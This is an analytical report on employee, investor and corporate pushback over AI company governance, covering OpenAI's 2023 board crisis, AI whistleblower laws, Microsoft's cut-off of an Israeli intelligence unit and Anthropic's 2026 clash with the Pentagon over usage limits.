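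Some campaigners have decided to oppose directors instead. In 2026 investors urged votes against Patricia Stonesifer, an Amazon director since 1997, complaining that the board had failed to "respond constructively to votes" (PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026)).

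## 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's staff, its board and the right to speak

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly every employee threatened to leave unless the board brought him back, and within days they had got the decision reversed. Unlike the campaigners at Google or Microsoft, they were not trying to limit what the company sold.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary to raise money, but the charity's board kept control of it. The board's duty was to see that advanced AI benefited humanity, even if investors lost out, so it was the body with the authority to restrain the company.

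### Five days in November

The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend, the board replaced Mira Murati, its first interim chief executive, while Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman a new AI subsidiary to run.

On Monday staff circulated a letter telling the directors to reinstate both men and resign. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people, including several executives, signed at first and that the count passed 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI (The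 Philadelphia Inquirer (2023)). Even so, the share was far larger than the roughly 6% of Google's workforce that joined the protest against Project Maven.

One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to remove Altman. The three other directors held out for one more day. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March.

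### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and one of its executives said publicly that it would match their pay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had licensed its technology, so the staff could have resumed much the same work there.

They also shared a financial interest. Employees held shares in OpenAI's future profits, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of those shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale depended on OpenAI surviving. Shares like these normally discourage people from leaving, but an employee with a $2 million stake who gave OpenAI a one-in-ten chance of surviving without Altman would have valued it at only $200,000. That employee would have had much less to lose by quitting and a lot to gain from Altman's return.

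The employees had powerful allies. Investors were pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Their managers, whom staff oppose in most campaigns, also signed the letter, so the episode is poor evidence of what employees can achieve without management's support.

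Staff alleged in the letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Closing a company may serve a charity's purpose if the company's work is dangerous. But if the same people continued their work at Microsoft, the board would lose OpenAI and slow the technology very little, and the researchers would no longer be under the charity's control.

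The employees who signed might not all have left. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Business Insider later reported that many had not wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign, but the directors did not know this when they had to decide.

### The case for the staff

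The board had given employees almost no explanation for a decision that put their jobs and savings at risk, and it appointed two interim chief executives in a weekend. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the staff letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". On this view, the staff rescued the charity's mission, because the directors were about to leave the charity with nothing to oversee. People are also free to quit when they lose confidence in their leaders.

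It is also unclear whether the staff overruled a decision about safety. A law firm reviewed the affair for the new board and concluded that Altman's dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, disputes that safety had nothing to do with it. She said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

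Whoever is right about the motive, dismissing the chief executive is the greatest power a board has over a company. After November 2023 any OpenAI director who wanted to hold back a profitable product over the chief executive's objections had to reckon with losing the staff. (OpenAI has since changed its ownership structure.)

### The exit agreements

Safety researchers at OpenAI had far less leverage in 2024, when they were few and lacked executives' support. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people, left in May. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and within two weeks set up a board safety committee that included Altman. There is no public evidence that the departures delayed a product.

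That same month Vox revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticise the company, which explained why former employees had been so quiet. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the agreements would have barred even criticism based on public facts, with no end date.

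Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They explain that the threat is especially effective at a private company because staff cannot sell their shares on an exchange and usually have to wait for a sale that the company organises. The company can also punish someone by excluding them from that sale. OpenAI could therefore use the same shares that had united its staff in November 2023 to put pressure on each of them when they left.

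OpenAI apologised within days and promised not to enforce the terms. The cause is unusually clear, because the company changed course only once the press had the documents. OpenAI also gave up little, since the clauses earned it no revenue and keeping them would have hurt its recruitment.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that employees were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account, because governments did not yet oversee the companies effectively. Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. All four still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

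They asked AI companies to accept four principles. The companies went furthest on the first.

| Request | What companies did |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risks, and no loss of vested equity for doing so | OpenAI had already released most former staff from such terms. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it had used similar clauses, and that October it barred any that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. |
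| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline, and Anthropic created an anonymous internal channel. Neither is known to have added an independent body. |
| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | OpenAI said it welcomed debate and later published its policy on raising concerns. Outsiders can hardly check the culture itself. |
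| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No frontier lab is known to have agreed. |

Companies have good reasons to resist the last request. An employee who misjudges a risk could hand a rival or a foreign government something valuable, and published information cannot be made secret again. The signatories accepted part of this argument, agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and that concerns should go first through an anonymous process of the kind in their second request, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go public. William Saunders, who signed, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or safety measures that give no competitive advantage (Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn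 about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). Saunders wanted a system that did not depend on trusting the company to deal with a concern by itself.

### California's law

The signatories had complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power.

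LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may now report violations of the law itself. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who sees the company ignoring its framework can therefore report a legal violation.

Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. Only "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, have explicit protection for this, and the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

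- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act, but has no explicit protection for going to the press. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors every quarter what comes through it.

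Late amendments removed protection for contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. LawAI considers this a serious gap because labs often hire contractors to test models for dangers. It also doubts that the $10,000 fine for retaliation would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a successful lawsuit could cost more. The attorney general's first annual report on whistleblower disclosures is due in 2027, so it is too early to tell how much employees use the law.

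### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by three Republicans and three Democrats, would go further. It would cover contractors and former staff as well as employees. They could report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties.

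| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Who could report a legal danger** | Employees responsible for safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **Size of the danger** | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "Substantial and specific" |
| **To whom** | State attorney general, federal authorities, people inside who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people inside who can act |
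| **Going to the press** | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |
| **What a worker could win** | Damages, legal fees, a court order | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

The bill would let workers take their case to a federal court if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days. The dismissed Google protesters had no such option under labour law. An engineer on $300,000 a year who spent four months out of work would get $200,000 in back pay, twice what the labour board could order. That is a tenth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, and Sayidali and colleagues warn that the bill does not clearly prohibit a company from taking back equity. They also want Congress to ban silencing agreements outright. The bill would make these agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, but someone deciding whether to speak may not know that.

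The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. In June its sponsors Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of that bill in October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

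Whistleblower protection has supporters in both parties but is seldom their first priority. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups cited that summer's whistleblowers in a September letter to the Senate but left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, includes such protections but would override some state AI laws (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). The three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

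### Lawful but contested uses

Most of the employees who have campaigned since 2018 objected to something legal. An engineer at OpenAI who thinks the company's 2026 contract with the Pentagon will lead to wrongful strikes has no violation to report if the contract is lawful. A strike that people order and supervise is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people it kills, because the law covers crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

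The federal bill might help an engineer who had evidence that the model often misidentified people and that managers had ignored the problem, but it would not help one who simply thought the war was wrong. Legislators can defend this distinction, since a law that protected every moral objection would let any employee pass confidential information to officials over a political disagreement.

Consumer products raise the same difficulty. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The three catastrophic risks in California's law do not include harm to children from a chatbot, so she would probably have needed to report a breach of the law to be protected.

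Even a protected warning only informs officials, who may have no power to stop a lawful sale. When the buyer is the federal government, the officials who receive the warning may work for the government themselves.

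## 2024 to 2026: Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit, which had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Employees had been protesting for more than a year to get Microsoft to stop all work for the Israeli military, but most of that work continued.

### The campaign and the dismissals

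Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid in 2024, according to The National (2026). Azure is the company's cloud computing service. Hossam Nasr, an organiser who worked on Azure, told Lazare in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that he had not known the Israeli military used it. In late October 2024, Nasr and a colleague, Abdo Mohamed, organised a vigil at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired Nasr by phone the next day and also fired Mohamed. In July 2026, labour board lawyers considered the case of two employees, probably Nasr and Mohamed, and advised that the law did not protect a protest about a customer.

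More than 1,000 employees signed the group's petition, according to Briefly's *Microsoft cuts off Azure surveillance support for Israel*. That is about 0.4% of Microsoft's roughly 228,000 employees, the same share that signed against its ICE contract in 2018. The campaign was too small to threaten mass resignations, so its members disrupted events. In April 2025 protesters interrupted Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, at a company event, and in May an engineer shouted down chief executive Satya Nadella at the annual developer conference. In August protesters camped at the headquarters and occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Police made arrests, and Microsoft fired some of the employees involved (ComplexDiscovery).

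Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting a shareholder proposal, says Microsoft fired four workers in 2025 after they joined protests. It also quotes a Bloomberg report that the company asked the FBI for help in tracking protests, worked with local authorities to try to prevent them, flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza" and deleted some internal posts.

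Microsoft says it respects employees' right to express their views but requires them to follow its policies and not disrupt the business. It had an obvious reason to call the police about people in its president's office. The email monitoring is harder to defend because a filter for the word "Gaza" also catches employees who are quietly reporting a problem with a customer, and the investors worried that it would deter such reports.

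### The first review

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 (Fortune). Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to find further facts. It said the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or had broken the terms of service.

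Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used software on their own machines, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the phone calls that the reviewers missed were on Microsoft's own servers, so neither gap explains why they missed them. A better explanation is that Microsoft does not open customers' files in such reviews and so relied on what its staff told it. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes how executives later faced the possibility that employees in Israel had concealed what they knew.

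### The phone calls

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. The reporters spoke to 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence and obtained leaked Microsoft documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

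Unit 8200 had kept the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects on its own servers. From 2022 it stored the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank in a separate area of Azure that Microsoft's engineers had helped design. By July 2025 the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

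Three intelligence sources said Unit 8200 had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that in the West Bank they often served as a basis for arrests. One officer said that when colleagues lacked a good reason to arrest someone, they found an excuse in the recordings. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. The unit's former commander, Yossi Sariel, had wanted wider surveillance since a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services.

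Nadella had met Sariel in late 2021 and, according to the leaked documents, called the partnership "critical". Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes and that the company had never known about the surveillance. The Israeli military said it followed international law. It later said that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found within weeks.

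### What Microsoft cut off

Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence so far supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The lawyers had examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages without opening the ministry's files.

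Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to one unit of the defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but The Guardian's sources identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft has not said how many subscriptions it disabled. Investors say the Israeli military has had at least 635.

The cut-off was the fourth step on the scale set out earlier, and it applied to only one military unit. Microsoft still protects Israeli networks against cyberattacks, and in June 2026 it was still selling the defence ministry software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation.

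No Azure for Apartheid called the decision a first victory but an insufficient one, because it left the vast majority of Microsoft's sales to the military untouched. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups wrote to Microsoft asking it to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by Israeli government bodies.

### Where the data went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that intelligence sources told The Guardian the unit planned to put them on the Amazon Web Services cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

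Nobody has publicly confirmed that the data reached a competing cloud. Microsoft later wrote that the ministry "apparently planned" to move it to one, but cited press reports for this, so it added no new evidence. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data in time and that the cut-off had not damaged their operations. They had reason to play down any damage. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* argued that Azure had no easy alternative, because moving so much data to a new system and retraining staff could take months. Copying recordings to another server is also easier than rebuilding the tools for searching them.

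By May 2026 the shift seemed to have spread well beyond Unit 8200. Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software, according to estimates in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, published by the Israeli business newspaper Globes. The estimates have no named source. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* repeats the account from Globes.

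If they are right, this is a clear case of displacement, and the new suppliers have less freedom to object than Microsoft had, under the reported terms of Project Nimbus. Microsoft ended its own role in the surveillance, which probably resumed after an interruption.

### Why Microsoft acted

Microsoft cut off the unit fifty days after the article, and the press investigation was the immediate cause. Employees had campaigned for more than a year, but the review they helped bring about had cleared the company. Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. His statement is better evidence than the timing alone, because an executive has little reason to credit a hostile newspaper unless the credit is deserved.

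But the journalists relied partly on sources who worked at Microsoft and on leaked internal documents. It is not known whether any of the sources or leakers belonged to No Azure for Apartheid. The leaks gave executives a specific allegation to check, which the petition and the disrupted speeches could not do. The public campaign probably made that allegation harder to ignore. Microsoft said it began its first review in response to concerns from employees and the public, and Smith announced the cut-off in a message to staff.

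Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could disable the services used in a breach and keep the rest of the relationship. Before that, the terms had given no protection because nobody at headquarters had enforced them. Google and Amazon have also faced staff protests and damaging press reports over Israel, but neither is known to have cut off an Israeli military unit, and the reported terms of their Nimbus contract would forbid it. Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender and was selling to the ministry on its standard terms. The comparison is imperfect because reporters had unusually detailed evidence about Microsoft.

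European law may have been another reason. Globes reports that Microsoft feared legal trouble over the use of servers in Europe, where privacy rules are strict. In 2022 the Israeli Justice Ministry had already warned that human rights laws in France and Germany might lead courts there to restrict services to Israel.

Investors probably had the least influence. In July 2025, about 60 of them, who together held $80 million of shares (less than 0.003% of the company), asked Microsoft to review how it checked for customers' misuse of its AI. Shareholders did not vote on the request until after the cut-off.

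The decision also cost Microsoft little. In 2023 the company expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $500 million would be $100 million a year, less than 0.04% of Microsoft's annual revenue of about $280 billion. And the unit had apparently already removed its data, so Microsoft would probably have lost much of that income anyway.

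### Objections to the cut-off

Israelis who rely on Unit 8200 to prevent attacks can object that an American company took away a security tool during a war. Ynet reports that many in Israel see the decision as ungrateful, because veterans of the unit founded companies that Microsoft bought to build its cybersecurity business.

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, warns that agencies in other countries may stop relying on private companies if a supplier can decide on its own to switch off an intelligence agency's systems. It is also unclear where a company should draw the line, since an agency can use Word or Excel for surveillance too. But Berger thinks that someone outside the security services has to check them, and that courts tend to defer to governments on national security, which in practice can leave the supplier to do it.

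Microsoft's position had changed. In 2019 Nadella had refused to withhold technology from democracies' elected institutions. In 2025 Smith told staff that Microsoft, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. The two statements are compatible if Microsoft can supply a democracy's army without accepting every use of its technology. Campaigners could add that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whose calls the unit recorded, cannot vote in Israeli elections.

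The cut-off has probably cost Microsoft some goodwill in Israel. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) describes the company's image there as being at a low point. Government ministries are moving to Google and Amazon, though Microsoft's loss of the Nimbus tender in 2021 had already given them a reason to do so. The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

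### The December 2025 votes

On 5 December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders voted on two human rights proposals. One, whose lead sponsor was an order of Catholic sisters, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, requested a report on whether the company's human rights due diligence prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud products. It won over 26% of the vote. The other, from an individual shareholder, requested a report on data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, and won over 27%, according to GeekWire. A proposal on the use of customers' data in AI won about 13%, one on AI sold to oil and gas companies won 8.75%, and two about censorship won less than 1% each.

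The board opposed all six. It said another report was unnecessary because Microsoft's due diligence already followed United Nations and OECD standards and outside experts had evaluated it (Combs, in *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal*). That argument was awkward because Microsoft had found evidence of misuse ten weeks earlier that its first review had missed, though the board could answer that the second review had worked.

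The proxy adviser ISS recommended voting for the due diligence report, and GeekWire calls such support rare for a first-time proposal. Its competitor Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal because it considered it part of the movement to boycott Israel. Shareholders who agreed with JLens had a reason to vote no even if they wanted better checks on customers.

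Support for the Microsoft proposal was high for 2025. Earlier that year, a similar request about conflict areas had received 4.5% of the vote at Alphabet, or roughly twice that excluding the founders' shares. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its result needs no such adjustment. The Guardian's findings probably also raised support, since Microsoft had confirmed part of them.

### The second review and the renewed proposal

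Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left the company in May 2026. Globes reports that headquarters had sent investigators to Israel and suspected local managers of hiding how the defence ministry used Azure, and that several other managers also left. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises Haimovich's record and mentions no misconduct. The No Azure for Apartheid campaign claimed credit for his departure but accused Microsoft of making him a scapegoat.

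Microsoft published an account of the second review on 4 June. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it said that Covington had finished its work and that the findings had not changed since September. It promised to:

- improve its checks before signing national security contracts;
- review how it oversees staff with security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
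- reconsider its policies periodically as a customer's work or a conflict changes;
- give employees clearer guidance on acceptable uses and on when to raise a question;
- give employees more ways to report concerns, including an anonymous channel it had opened the previous autumn.

The review of clearances addresses a likely weakness in the first investigation, because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may not be free to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. Employees could use the new channel to warn executives about a problem before it reaches a newspaper, but only if they trust Microsoft not to punish them, and some will not after the dismissals and the email monitoring.

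Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that Microsoft had not explained its methods or said whether the military used the recordings to choose targets. It also objected that the company had not accepted responsibility, offered a remedy or set deadlines. The complaint about methods is a little unfair, since Microsoft did say that the lawyers used only its business records. But because of that restriction, the company could not say what the recordings were used for. The Decoder notes that Microsoft also left out the departures in Israel.

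The December vote may have encouraged some of these changes, but Microsoft had already promised in August 2025 to publish its findings. It also chose the lawyers and wrote the summary itself. The investors want an assessment of whether Microsoft's checks work for customers in general, including US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which reportedly tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025.

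The Catholic order and 55 other shareholders have therefore filed the due diligence proposal again. Together they hold more than $300 million of shares, almost four times the previous year's total. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Microsoft has promised to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027 even if the SEC abolishes its shareholder proposal rule. The vote is due on 8 December 2026. Under the SEC's current thresholds, the proposal needs at least 15% of the vote to be sure of a place on the ballot if the investors file it a third time.

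## Early 2026: Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signs

Microsoft was able to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 because its terms of service banned mass surveillance. A few months later the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told its AI suppliers to drop such limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract.

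### Anthropic's two limits

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military did with Claude.

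In autumn 2025 officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had different reasons for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law does not resolve his objection, because he objects to something the law allows.

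Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was mainly technical. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help improve them. Anthropic's objection was much narrower than that of the Google employees who had not wanted their company to build any warfare technology.

### The ultimatum

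Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

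After Amodei refused, Trump used social media to announce the government-wide ban on Anthropic. Hegseth then barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with the company, even those that had nothing to do with defence. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, relying on a memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, called the company hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying they were "very close". The government seems to have wanted to punish Anthropic and keep its product. Scientific American reported that a senior official had already told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price".

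### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the future of the armed forces. Microsoft had also appealed to democratic control when it defended its army headset contract in 2019.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer argues that when the military depends on a company's AI, the company creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses.

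Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The first example is more worrying, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

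Anthropic's best reply is that the department could have bought from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. For weapons, what counts as "lawful" depends partly on the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite, so the Pentagon would set some of its own limits. The surveillance limit is harder to defend on democratic grounds, because Congress could ban the purchase of personal data and has not. A supporter of the government can say that a company should not overrule that choice.

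### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The law at issue in California concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures there on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers still argued that such models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate, according to Fortune (2026), but that argument would apply equally to OpenAI's models.

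The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read a 2018 procurement law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic cannot alter a model it has delivered, but it shapes each new version through training, and the majority thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions. They also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

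Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about the risk to other suppliers.

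According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now, while Lin's ruling remains in effect and blocks the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

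### OpenAI signs

Earlier that week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company would also refuse to let its models run autonomous weapons. He was already negotiating with the Pentagon, according to an Atlantic report relayed by Hvylya.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it would protect its red lines by running the models only in the cloud, using its own safety software and involving security-cleared employees. It also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

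OpenAI's approach is a serious alternative to Anthropic's because OpenAI may be able to detect a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic's limits existed only in writing. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and had told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

But the contract's wording is weaker than the red lines. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, but in the published text only the directive on autonomous weapons has a clear date. The text cites the surveillance laws by name and year of passage, which a court could read as including later amendments.

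### Letters across the labs

Employees of Google and OpenAI had meanwhile written an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, while the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)). The count soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). About half of the signatories gave their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand.

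More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models. The Decoder noted that Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

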